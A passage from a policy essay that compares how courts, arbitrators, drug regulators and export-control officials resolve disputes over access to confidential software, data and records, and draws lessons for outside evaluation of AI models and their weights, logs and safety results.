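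The machine also lacked a working check that would shut it down after a catastrophic error. The court ordered the state to restore the check, though it saw no basis for thinking that the missing check had made any pending result inaccurate. The court found the code's overall style and design acceptable, rejecting the defendants' broadest complaint, that the code followed no design standard and was too flawed to trust. According to the court clerk's summary of the opinion, an "exhaustive review" had revealed "few actual errors". The court allowed the prosecutions to resume, but required the state to lock the software against changes by anyone except the manufacturer, print the version number on each result and give public notice of revisions.

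King found at least one problem without the code. His first report had already recommended a stricter limit on how far apart two readings could be. The court set a stricter limit and barred prosecutors from using results outside it to prove that a driver was over the legal limit.

Inspecting the code also could not reveal a problem that arose later. Courthouse News reports that prosecutors charged an officer with failing to use the required type of thermometer when calibrating Alcotest machines. In 2018 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that results from machines calibrated without it were inadmissible, which cast doubt on more than 20,000 tests. The 2007 order in *State v. Chun* had limited the experts' review to whether two versions of the software "reliably analyze, record and report" test results. An inspection of an AI model could miss similar problems if it covers the model but not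 how the developer tests or monitors it.

### A defendant who wanted his own expert

Thirteen years after *Chun*, a lower New Jersey court decided that inspection by a neutral expert was not enough. In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had taken. Some of the DNA on them was too scarce or too mixed for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele program identified Pickett as a source of DNA on both items.

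Pickett's lawyers asked for TrueAllele's source code before they cross-examined Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder and the prosecution's expert. Cybergenetics offered a supervised inspection on an isolated computer, with video surveillance, handwritten notes only, and an automatic $1 million penalty for any breach. The company later relaxed some of its terms but kept the penalty and the handwritten-notes rule. The trial judge refused to order anything more.

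In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the state's Appellate Division reversed that decision. It held that a defendant facing evidence from novel software of this kind can have the source code and development records under a protective order, if he shows a particular need for them. A judge should consider:

1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering production, including how far expert testimony supports the request
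2. how specific the request is
3. how the court can protect the company's intellectual property
4. any other relevant factors unique to the case

Pickett satisfied the court on all four. Prosecutors had pointed to 36 studies validating TrueAllele, but only seven had been published in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six of those. None of the studies had checked whether the code correctly carried out the method. As for protecting the company, a federal court in California uses a model order for valuable patent cases that contains no automatic penalty. Perlin had argued that reading the program's 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years. The court took this as a reason to let the defence expert run and test the code, because reading it and taking notes by hand would clearly not be enough.

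The fourth factor was the type of software. TrueAllele produces a likelihood ratio, which compares the possibility that the suspect contributed to the DNA with the possibility that an unrelated person did. A laboratory can check a breath test against a blood sample, but no independent measurement shows what the ratio should have been, so the court thought it especially important to examine how the program reached it.

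The court wanted an expert "working on behalf of someone in defendant's shoes" to do the evaluation. Its best evidence for this was the Forensic Statistical Tool, a similar program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge ordered the release of its code, a defence expert found that the program left some DNA data out of its calculations without notifying the user. Validation studies had not revealed this. The city later announced that it would phase the program out.

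The court's other examples are weaker. It wrote that the review in *Chun* had revealed "significant source code errors", which is hard to reconcile with the higher court's finding in that case that the code was acceptable overall. It also cited mistakes that analysts had found in the code of STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele, but conceded later in the opinion that testing had revealed them first. STRmix (2021) responded that outside groups' briefs supporting Pickett contained some incorrect statements about its program.

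Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider because they thought it had "relied on incorrect information", according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). The trial judge issued a protective order on 1 March 2021, and a request for permission to appeal followed three weeks later. Cybergenetics' list of rulings, *TrueAllele Source Code*, records no later step in the case, so it is unclear whether Pickett's expert ever examined the program.

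Most other courts on the company's list have refused access, most recently one in Georgia in February 2026. However, a Virginia court ordered production and issued a protective order in December 2020. *Pickett* is a useful precedent for requesters, but it is far from the usual American rule.

Even when defendants can demand an inspection, they may not carry one out. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), a trial judge admitted DNA evidence from STRmix in a murder case after twelve days of testimony and argument. Computer scientists for the defence had testified that a comprehensive review of the program was essential, but the judge noted that none had completed one for the hearing and that they had looked at the supporting documents, "called it lacking, and gone no further".

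*Pickett* also rests on a defendant's right to a fair trial, which a newspaper or an auditor can't invoke. Its reasoning about testing applies to AI more readily than its emphasis on source code does. TrueAllele's code contains the rules that produce its answers, but a language model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, so reading only the code that runs a chatbot would reveal little about what the chatbot might do.

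### A credit score in Austria

European data protection law requires a company to show its secret to a public decision-maker when someone affected by an automated decision asks for an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it. Dun & Bradstreet objected that this would reveal a trade secret, and lost in court. When the customer asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying that Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough.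 She challenged the refusal, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be an adequate explanation, and the company did not necessarily have to hand one over. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

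If a company believes that requested information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person requesting it may see. Austrian law generally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that a country can't decide the outcome in advance this way.

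This takes the first decision about secrecy away from the company, which is the main thing missing from most private contracts with evaluators. The public pays for the review, and either side can challenge the authority's decision in court. But the right belongs to people whose data a company has used in an automated decision, so a researcher who wants a model's training data can't rely on it. An authority that receives a complex model may also need outside experts to understand it. Winning a ruling may not be enough either, since the city declined to enforce the customer's.

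### Arbitration under the JAMS rules

A developer and a requester can agree to arbitration in their contract or after a dispute begins. Under the JAMS rules, which took effect on 14 June 2024, if the parties can't agree on a single arbitrator, JAMS sends them at least five candidates it has approved for technical disputes. Each side can strike two and rank the rest.

Under Rule 16.1(b), the developer meets its duty to produce an AI system by giving one or more experts access to it in a secured environment that the developer sets up. The rule covers hardware, software, models and training data. The experts may not "transmit or remove any produced materials or information". Taken literally, this ban would prevent them from reporting anything they learned, so the parties should agree in advance what a report may contain and who checks it for secrets.

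Wolters Kluwer's *JAMS Publishes Artificial Intelligence Arbitration Rules, but Are They Fit for Purpose?* calls this process novel, though it closely resembles source code inspection in ordinary software cases.

The arbitrator appoints a neutral expert only if both sides ask for one, so either side can block the appointment. The arbitrator looks first at a list that JAMS keeps. The rule does not specify who chooses the experts if no neutral expert is appointed, though it seems to leave each side free to send its own. A neutral expert's evidence consists of testimony at the hearing and a written report on the arbitrator's questions.

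Abbott and Garrie (2024) argue that a neutral expert brings independence, saves money by avoiding a "battle of the experts" and stays focused on the arbitrator's questions. Ryan Abbott helped create the rules, so he is writing as an advocate, but the ten extra days of testimony in *Chun* support the claim about saving money.

Arbitration can also be much faster than the courts. The rules give the parties 75 days after a preliminary meeting to gather ordinary evidence and 105 days for expert evidence. The hearing should start within 135 days of the meeting, unless the arbitrator allows more time. In court, the publishers' dispute with OpenAI over 20 million logs took 20 months. In an emergency, JAMS usually appoints a temporary arbitrator within 24 hours. An evaluator shut out shortly before a model's release could use this procedure, but would have to show that it would suffer immediate loss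 or damage without an order.

Arbitration can't help a requester who has no agreement to arbitrate, but it could help an evaluator with a contract. Apollo's published terms leave open what happens if Apollo rejects a redaction that OpenAI requests, and a clause sending such disputes to an arbitrator would fill that gap. The loser would have little recourse, because American courts overturn awards only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. Courts don't normally overturn an award because the arbitrator was mistaken about what an expert found.

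Arbitration is usually private, so outsiders can't easily tell how often anyone has used the inspection rule or whether it worked. For now, the arguments for it are based on its design and on experience with source code.

### Would a neutral find what an opponent would?

A requester's own expert has a strong incentive to keep looking after the first few checks find nothing, while a neutral expert may do exactly what the instructions ask and stop. Because the requester has not seen the material, they can't tell whether the neutral expert overlooked something.

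The New York DNA program is the best evidence for this worry, since a defence expert found what the earlier studies had missed. A neutral expert might also have found it if asked whether the code used all the data the published method required, but the defence expert had the advantage of choosing what to check.

Experts hired by the requester are paid to make small faults look serious, and in *Chun* the court dismissed much of the defendants' criticism as a matter of style or theory. A requester with little money may also be unable to hire a good enough expert, but a judge who appoints a neutral expert can make the richer side pay most of the fee.

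Being able to put questions to a neutral expert helps a requester who knows what to ask. Rule 706 lets both sides question the expert directly, while under the JAMS rules a party has to persuade the arbitrator to include its questions in the expert's instructions. But the publishers suing OpenAI say they did not learn for two years that the company had tools for searching its data. If so, they could not have asked a neutral expert to examine those tools during that time.

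The neutral expert could reduce this problem by first giving both sides a list of the available records and tools, without revealing secrets, and then taking questions in more than one round. A second round would let the requester follow up on unexpected answers, which was difficult in the Hugging Face inquiry because its seven questions were fixed.

The requester gives up little by accepting a neutral party when the question is narrow, because both sides can agree in advance how to check the answer. Such questions include whether a dataset contains certain books, or whether a redacted passage falls into an agreed category. The requester has a good case for sending its own expert when the search is for unknown faults. That expert can work in the developer's secured room under a protective order, while a neutral party decides what may leave the room.

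## Medicines: the regulator sees the file and outsiders apply for the data

A court has to find a neutral expert for each case, but a drug regulator has thousands on its permanent staff. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines a company's evidence before the company can sell a new medicine. It also decides how much of that evidence to release to outsiders. Companies rarely resist showing their evidence to the FDA, because they can't sell the drug otherwise. Outsiders have to apply for records, and some wait for years.

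### No data, no approval

A company starts by sending the FDA an application. Part 314 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) requires the application to cover the drug's chemistry and manufacture, the animal tests, how the human body absorbs and clears the drug, and the results of human trials. The company also submits data on individual patients so the FDA's statisticians can rerun the analysis.

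Inspectors can visit the factory and the trial clinics to compare the original records with the company's submission. Under eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* (2026), the FDA can refuse approval if a company doesn't give inspectors an adequate opportunity to examine its facilities and records. The FDA can also decline to review an application that has obvious gaps.

A drug company that argues with the FDA about a missing study loses sales for as long as the argument lasts, so delay hurts the party that holds the data. Anthropic could keep selling its models when it withheld material from METR's report. Few AI regulators have the FDA's leverage, since developers in most places can release a model without anyone's approval. The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, but only after a procedure, and the model may stay on sale in the meantime.

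The FDA's power leaves a company with few places to turn when it thinks the agency has made a scientific mistake. It can go through these steps:

1. It discusses the problem with the officials who reviewed the application.
2. It asks for a meeting with their managers. It may suggest bringing in outside experts, but the FDA chooses whom to invite.
3. The FDA may refer a major question to one of its advisory committees of outside experts, whose recommendations it doesn't have to follow.
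4. If the FDA still won't approve the drug, the company can request a formal hearing and eventually go to court.

The company can also appeal to successively more senior FDA officials, who aim to answer within 30 days. That is far quicker than a lawsuit, but these officials all work for the agency that made the original decision. An AI developer who thought a regulator had asked for too much would want someone outside the regulator to decide at least one stage of the appeal. A regulator that can't block a product would need this outside stage more, because developers would have less reason to put up with its mistakes.

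### What the FDA has to keep secret

The FDA can demand so much partly because its staff must protect what they see. In a notice on its disclosure rules, the FDA lists the Trade Secrets Act and section 301(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act among the laws that bind it. An official who violates the Trade Secrets Act can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

These duties apply even within the government. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), the FDA can share many confidential records with another federal agency only if that agency agrees in writing not to pass them on without permission. Sharing trade secrets is subject to stricter limits. AI developers who fear leaks from a regulator could reasonably ask for similar protection, which is stronger than the confidentiality agreements they sign with evaluators.

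Before approval, the FDA won't normally confirm that it has received an application unless the company has already announced it. *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (Ulrich and Lurie, 2025) cites the agency's finding that companies had disclosed 97.6% of the applications they filed in 2016, so the rule protects very little. But the FDA long used it to withhold other documents as well, on the grounds that releasing them would reveal that an application existed. Ulrich and Lurie work for a consumer group that campaigns for more openness, and Lurie is a former FDA associate commissioner.

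Once a vaccine or other biological product is licensed, an FDA rule makes all its safety and effectiveness data "immediately available for public disclosure", unless there are extraordinary circumstances. Manufacturing methods stay secret even after licensing.

The FDA's definition of a trade secret makes this division easier. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, define it as something commercially valuable and directly related to the process of making a product. That would cover a way of coating a tablet but not the finding that the tablet causes liver damage. The company can still argue that the finding is confidential commercial information, which has weaker protection.

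An AI regulator could divide a developer's material in much the same way. Weights and training methods resemble a manufacturing process, which a regulator may need to inspect but the public does not. Safety test results are more like trial data. The division would be less clear for AI, because a report on how a model helped with a dangerous task may itself be dangerous to publish, unlike a report of liver damage.

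### An outsider's request, step by step

Anyone can ask the FDA for records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), without giving a reason. The Act has several exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else, usually a company. When a request involves such material, the FDA's rules set out these steps:

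1. The requester describes the records in writing. The FDA has 20 working days to respond, and can extend this if the request is large or requires consultation.
2. If the FDA thinks it may have to release something the company has marked as confidential, it sends the company a copy of the request.
3. The company has 10 working days to object and give all its reasons.
4. The FDA decides. If it rejects the objections, it shows the company the records as it intends to release them and waits another five working days.
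5. The company can use those days to ask a federal court to stop the release.
6. If the FDA refuses the request instead, the requester can appeal to a more senior official within 90 days, and can then sue.

The FDA removes patients' names and other identifying details before it releases anything, whether or not anyone objects, so patients don't depend on the company to defend their privacy. ChatGPT's users had no such standing protection when OpenAI and the publishers negotiated over the users' logs.

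If the requester sues, the FDA requires the company to join the case, defend the secrecy of its own records, and prepare a list of the disputed documents if the court wants one. If the company does not join, the FDA can treat its claim of confidentiality as abandoned. An arbiter for AI disputes would do well to copy this, since it puts the work on whoever benefits from the secrecy and discourages companies from marking everything confidential.

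The requester has less of a say. The FDA tells them that it has consulted the company, but its rules don't give them a chance to answer the company's objections before it decides. They may not learn what the company objected to until they are in court.

The 20-day deadline is often unrealistic. Ulrich and Lurie report that the FDA received nearly 12,000 requests in the 2024 financial year. It finished 81.9% of the simple ones on time but only 30.1% of the complex ones, and it ended the year with 3,967 requests and appeals outstanding. It was still much faster than from 2008 to 2017, when it finished 28.8% of simple requests and 9% of complex ones on time. Large staff cuts in 2025 put those gains at risk.

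### Secrecy without proof of harm

Until 2019, a company that wanted to keep its information out of a FOIA release often had to show that disclosure would cause it "substantial competitive harm". In a case about grocery shops, the Supreme Court abolished that test.

The *Argus Leader*, a newspaper in South Dakota, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in from food stamps. The department refused, and a district court ordered it to release the figures. According to FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020), the department decided not to appeal, so a grocers' trade association joined the case and appealed instead. If the association had not been allowed to join, the shops would have lost because the government had stopped defending them.

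The association won. The court ruled that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy, according to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The court left open whether the assurance is necessary, because the shops had one. It found that the ordinary meaning of "confidential" does not require substantial competitive harm.

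Justice Stephen Breyer and two colleagues agreed that the old test was too strict, but would still have required "genuine harm" to the owner's economic or business interests. Breyer argued that people only file FOIA requests for information that isn't already public, so a company's secrecy alone can't justify withholding it. He wrote that a tool for examining the relationship between government and business "should not be unavailable whenever government and business ...".

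Breyer's test is better suited to disputes over AI. A developer keeps almost everything about its models private, so a test based on what it usually keeps private would protect an embarrassing safety result as fully as a training method. Congress has partly restored a harm requirement. A 2016 amendment to FOIA, which did not apply to the newspaper's older request, allows agencies to withhold records only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that an exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. Courts have disagreed about what this adds to Exemption 4.

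The best argument for the majority's view is that companies share more when they trust the government to keep their information confidential. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggested that the ruling might make some companies more willing to share information. That willingness matters little for new drugs, since companies have to submit their data anyway, but it matters more in AI, where governments often depend on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

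The assurance of privacy also gives an agency some control. The Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Changes necessary to implement report recommendations* (2025) explains that, under Justice Department advice, an agency implies a promise of secrecy unless it indicates otherwise when it receives the information. The FDA could therefore tell companies in advance that it will publish certain documents, though it might have to change its regulations first. It gives no such warning. A new AI regulator could list what it will publish before any developer submits anything.

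### From 500 pages a month to 55,000

A requester with a clear right to records can still wait decades for them. In 2021 a group called Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency asked for the data behind the FDA's approval of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, and sued the agency that September. The FDA proposed to release about 12,000 pages over several months and then 500 pages a month.

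At the pace the FDA proposed, releasing the file's more than 300,000 pages would have taken over 50 years. Snopes' *Does FDA Want Until 2076 To Release Vaccine Data?* (2021) found that the FDA considered this pace standard and had not asked to delay the release until 2076, contrary to claims on social media. The date followed from the size of the file. As estimates of the page count grew, the wait discussed in court rose to 75 years.

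Judge Mark Pittman rejected the proposal on 6 January 2022, in *Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022). He accepted that the request might be "unduly burdensome" but found it was of "paramount public importance". He ordered the FDA to release the first 12,000 pages by the end of the month and then 55,000 pages every 30 days, 110 times the rate it had offered. The FDA could redact exempt passages but had to release the rest of each page at the same time.

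The FDA said in December 2023 that it had finished producing the documents. Four months later the group learned from a related case that the FDA might have left out the file on the vaccine's earlier emergency authorisation, which contained about a million more pages. The FDA confirmed this in July 2024. In October 2024 it argued that it had already spent more than $3.5 million producing over a million documents and that its response had been adequate, according to ASCP's *FDA Asks Federal Judge To Throw Out Public Records Lawsuit* (2024).

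The FDA had told Judge Pittman that the branch responsible once operated with ten people and that new employees needed two years of training. He replied that people become astronauts in less time. In *Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency v. Food and Drug Administration* (2025), he refused to suspend the agency's deadline of 30 June 2025 and wrote that it had "attempted to hide the file's existence".

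The faster release meant longer waits for other requesters. Pittman had also ordered the FDA to release records on Moderna's vaccine and on Pfizer's vaccine for adolescents by June 2025. The agency had expected that file to contain 450,000 pages and, according to the Department of Justice's *Pub. Health & Med. Pros. for Transparency v. FDA* (2023), had asked for at least 23.5 years to release it. According to the Department of Justice's *Wright v. HHS* (2025), the FDA had to produce 90,000 to 180,000 pages a month to get through about 5.7 million pages of vaccine records.

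In January 2024 Judge Randolph Moss in Washington let the FDA suspend work for six months on another group's request for vaccine safety records. The Department of Justice's *Child.'s Health Def. v. FDA* (2024) quotes him as saying that 500 pages a month was within the range his court typically required, and that it might seem unfair for one requester to take up most of the agency's resources. He did not think he could interfere with another judge's order. In July 2025 a third judge extended the delay in a separate case, partly because the FDA had lost staff.

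Pittman was right that a release spread over 50 years would be nearly worthless. But three judges, each looking only at their own cases, could not sensibly divide one small office's work. Someone with authority over all the requests could have had the office release the safety data most people wanted before the less useful pages. AI developers would face a similar problem if several regulators, auditors and courts demanded logs at once, and an arbiter who saw only one dispute at a time could make it worse.

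### Publishing the refusals

When the FDA decides not to approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. Until recently, the public usually saw such a letter only if the company published it or the FDA later approved the drug.

Companies' own accounts were a poor substitute for the FDA's rejection letters. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026) cites a 2015 analysis that found companies had never disclosed 85% of the safety and effectiveness problems identified in the letters. Seven letters mentioned higher death rates among patients who received the drug, but only one of the matching press releases did. These omissions could mislead investors, as well as researchers planning trials of similar drugs.

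In 2018 the FDA considered publishing at least parts of the letters, but concluded that removing confidential material would take too much of its reviewers' time. In July 2025, under a new commissioner, Marty Makary, it published more than 200 letters, most of which were already public. That September it added 89 about drugs it had not approved and said it would publish future letters promptly after sending them.

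The policy lasted about seven months. In April 2026 a law firm acting for an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to involve companies more and to remove all confidential information before publishing letters, citing details the agency had failed to redact in letters to two companies. Another company, Capricor, complained that the FDA had published its letter without warning and misinterpreted its data. The FDA paused publication that month. It has since proposed a rule to give the policy a firmer legal basis, and Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reported in July that a formal answer to the petition was due in October.

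*Transparency so radical it overlooks law and tradition*, an article by industry lawyers on Mondaq, had argued that the policy appeared to break the FDA's own regulations on pending applications. Ulrich and Lurie, who want the letters published, also concluded that the FDA should change those regulations first.

The FDA gives a company 10 working days to object when a single outsider requests a document, yet Capricor says it got no notice before the agency published its refusal letter. A short notice period would have been a small burden and might have let the company catch the redaction mistakes. Publishing refusals is still a good idea, and AI regulators could adopt it. If a regulator or auditor finds a model unsafe to release, other developers can learn from the reasons, which the company has a strong incentive to play down.

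### Europe asks the company to prepare the public copy

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes more. It releases most documents on request under one policy and proactively publishes clinical study reports under another. These reports describe in detail how a trial was run and what it found. The EMA also publishes its refusals on the same timetable as its approvals, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter.

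According to a 2021 comparison cited by Ulrich and Lurie, the EMA had published clinical data without a request on 147 medicines since 2015, Canada's regulator on 73 since 2019, and the FDA on one. The FDA had invited companies to volunteer study reports for nine drugs, but they were reluctant, and the agency ended the effort in 2020. AI companies' voluntary promises of openness deserve some suspicion, since drug companies hesitated to share even documents that Europe was already publishing.

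The EMA requires the company to prepare a copy of the report with proposed redactions and to justify them, and then decides which to accept. If the FDA had required such a copy when Pfizer applied for approval, it would have had far less work when the requests came. An AI regulator could require the same of developers, who know best which details are sensitive, as long as it had the staff to check their proposals.

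A company that disagrees with the EMA can go to the EU's courts. In *PTC Therapeutics International v EMA* (2020), a company tried to stop the EMA from releasing a report on its trial of a drug for muscular dystrophy. The Court of Justice held that the EMA did not have to presume such reports confidential. The company had to explain specifically how releasing particular passages would harm its commercial interests, and it had not done so. Anthropic's letter to the House of Commons committee would probably fail that test, because it gave one general reason for all its redactions.

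The EMA suspended most publication of study reports in late 2018, while it was moving from London to Amsterdam, and began to resume it only in 2023. Outsiders see more in Europe than in the United States, but European regulators have often seen less than the FDA because they have traditionally relied more on companies' analyses. The FDA reruns those analyses with data on individual patients.

### Independent panels for trial data

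A study report gives a trial's results, but researchers who want to check the analysis or study a new question need the data on each patient. Several drug companies now let an outside panel decide who gets that data. No American law required them to, so these panels are medicine's closest equivalent to an arbiter that AI developers could set up by agreement.

The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project gives its panel the most power. It began in 2011 with Medtronic, a device maker accused of exaggerating the benefits of a bone-growth product used in spinal surgery. Medtronic paid for the project and supplied its trial data, and Yale chose two teams, in Oregon and York, to analyse the data separately. In 2013 both reported that the product had little or no meaningful advantage for patients over a bone graft. They differed on details, such as how much weight to give the product's higher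 rate of bone fusion. Readers could compare the two analyses to see which conclusions depended on the analyst, which METR's readers could not do with its redacted evidence.

In 2014 Johnson & Johnson gave the Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project the final say over requests for its trial data. Researchers submit a plan, which YODA posts online. Yale's reviewers ask whether the scientific purpose is clear, whether the work would add to general medical knowledge and whether the data could answer the question. The company can advise on whether the data exist and can be shared safely, but it has no veto. Researchers must agree not to use the data for lawsuits or commercial purposes.

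| | Who runs it | Who rules on a request | The company's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| YODA Project | Academics at Yale | Yale | Advises on practical obstacles; Johnson & Johnson gave up its veto |
| ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com | Begun by the drug company GSK in 2013; others joined | An independent panel, whose management passed to the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity | Checks requests first; some companies reserved a right to decline those that posed a competitive risk |
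| Vivli | A non-profit that opened its platform in 2018 | The company or an independent panel, as the company chooses | May keep the whole decision |

The panel at ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com considered questions similar to YODA's, along with the researchers' qualifications, conflicts of interest and plans to publish. GSK appointed the first members, which was a weakness, but handing that job to a charity largely fixed it. A right to decline requests on competitive grounds is harder to defend, because a company could use it to refuse data for the studies most likely to embarrass it. Vivli's flexibility has probably helped it attract data from more organisations, but the "independent" route may not be available for the trial a requester needs.

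All these services can offer data in a secure online workspace, where researchers can run analyses without taking a copy. This protects patients but makes it harder to combine data from trials held by different services, each with its own application and contract.

Navar and colleagues, in *Use of Open Access Platforms for Clinical Trial Data* (2016), found that people had requested only about 15% of the more than 3,000 trials available on three services, including YODA and ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com. Analysing someone else's trial takes money and months of work, and many of the trials may have interested nobody, so the low figure doesn't mean that the panels reviewing requests turned people away. It suggests that companies were wrong to fear many hostile requests, and AI developers may have less to fear than they think.

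The panels could not handle every kind of AI material. A company can prepare trial data for sharing by replacing names with codes, shifting dates and grouping ages. Researchers can still use the records to answer most medical questions, because those depend on averages across patients. Model weights have no equivalent treatment, because the danger comes from what the whole model can do. Removing the dangerous abilities would make the model useless to an evaluator who wanted to measure them.

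Logs contain records of individual people, as trial data do, but a conversation can identify someone in ways that a table of blood pressures does not. Trial participants sign consent forms, which can permit other researchers to use their data, and a panel can check what they agreed to. A developer could ask its users for similar permission and give a panel control over only the conversations of users who agreed. Those users might differ from the rest, so the sample would be better for studying whether a model ever behaves in a certain way than for studying how often it does.

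Johnson & Johnson kept its data but gave up the power to decide who could use it. An AI developer could now do the same by contract for its logs and safety-test results, even without a regulator that has the FDA's powers.

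## Export control: how governments judge security claims

Medicines regulators mostly weigh commercial secrets and patients' privacy, while export control officials have more experience with the objection that sharing a technology would endanger security. In the United States, these officials handle tens of thousands of licence applications a year, under a procedure that involves four departments and sets a deadline for each step. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market without following that procedure.

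### Showing someone a file can be an export

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian technology with possible military uses. A company can export technology under these rules without sending anything abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule that releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, and someone born in China who later became a British citizen counts as British.

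If a British evaluator reads a controlled file in a supervised room in San Francisco, that counts as the developer exporting it to Britain. Locked doors and a ban on copying make theft harder, but whether an export has occurred depends on what the evaluator learns. A developer may have to check the nationality of everyone on an evaluation team. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the rule can also apply to contractors who access a controlled model through another company's software.

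Export law exempts published information, so a foreign evaluator can study weights that anyone may download. Weights shown in confidence are not published, so the promise of secrecy that protects a developer's trade secrets also keeps the weights subject to export law.

Most unpublished technology doesn't need an export licence for most countries. Whether a licence is needed depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. A developer that turns down a foreign evaluator because of export law should be able to say which rule applies to which item and which person.

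### Which rules cover weights

A developer would now have trouble naming an export control rule that specifically covers model weights. In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security added the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations to its list of controlled technology. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it.

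Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. If the text is still in the regulations, a later administration could start enforcing it. Either way, BIS is not applying the entry for weights. It can still restrict exports for military intelligence uses in certain countries, and it can tell a company in writing that a particular export needs a licence.

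Handing over a model's weights would probably count as releasing technology, because the weights and architecture together make up the whole working model. Letting someone chat with the model is different, because BIS took the view in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. BIS added in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release.

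On that reading, an evaluator in London can do black-box tests without the developer needing a licence. Grey-box access is harder to classify, because the answer would probably depend on how much the internal values revealed about the model's design, and somebody would have to examine them. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items. If it passes, keeping the weights on the developer's own servers may no longer avoid the need for a licence.

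### A contested licence, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to show controlled weights to an Indian evaluator, and government departments disagree about whether it should. Under Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, the case reaches the President within 90 days if every department keeps appealing (Federal Register, *Administration of Export Controls*, 1995).

| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed | Running total |
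|---|---|---|---|
| First check | Commerce, which sends the application to the other departments | 9 days | 9 days |
| Review | Defense, State and Energy each recommend approval or refusal | 30 days | 39 days |
| Operating Committee | The chair, whom Commerce appoints, after hearing the departments | 14 days | 53 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries from the departments, by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 days |
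| Export Administration Review Board | The heads of the departments, by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 days |
| The President | The President | 5 days to appeal, no limit on the decision | 90 days |

A department that misses the 30-day deadline counts as having no objection, so it can't block an application by ignoring the request. Only a department that disagrees can appeal to the next level, and a senior official has to sign the appeal. This discourages appeals over small matters. Some delays, such as a check on the foreign recipient, don't count toward the time limit, so a difficult case can last longer than 90 days.

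The departments have different interests. Commerce, for example, has reason to help American companies sell abroad, while Defense worries more about what a foreign army could do with the product. An official who says an export is too dangerous has to persuade people who may want to allow it and who can see the same secret intelligence. Most AI developers' security claims face a weaker test, because the developer usually both makes the claim and decides whether to accept it.

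But the evaluator has no part in the process, so they can't attend the committees or answer doubts about their own trustworthiness. The developer applies for the licence, and if Commerce intends to refuse, the developer normally learns the reasons, as far as security allows, and has 20 days to respond. None of the four departments has the job of arguing that outsiders should be able to examine a powerful model. Nobody in the process can make a developer apply if it doesn't want to share its weights.

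Companies that dispute an export decision can get little help from the courts, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies. They can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or acted outside their legal powers, but they generally can't ask a judge to decide whether the officials weighed the risk sensibly.

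Outsiders can't easily learn from past decisions either. FOIA Advisor notes a ruling that let an agency withhold export control records from a requester under a confidentiality clause in the same Act.

### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had safeguards against misuse, including hacking. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic gave it to fewer customers.

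At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it cut off everyone. On its face, the order also shut out Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

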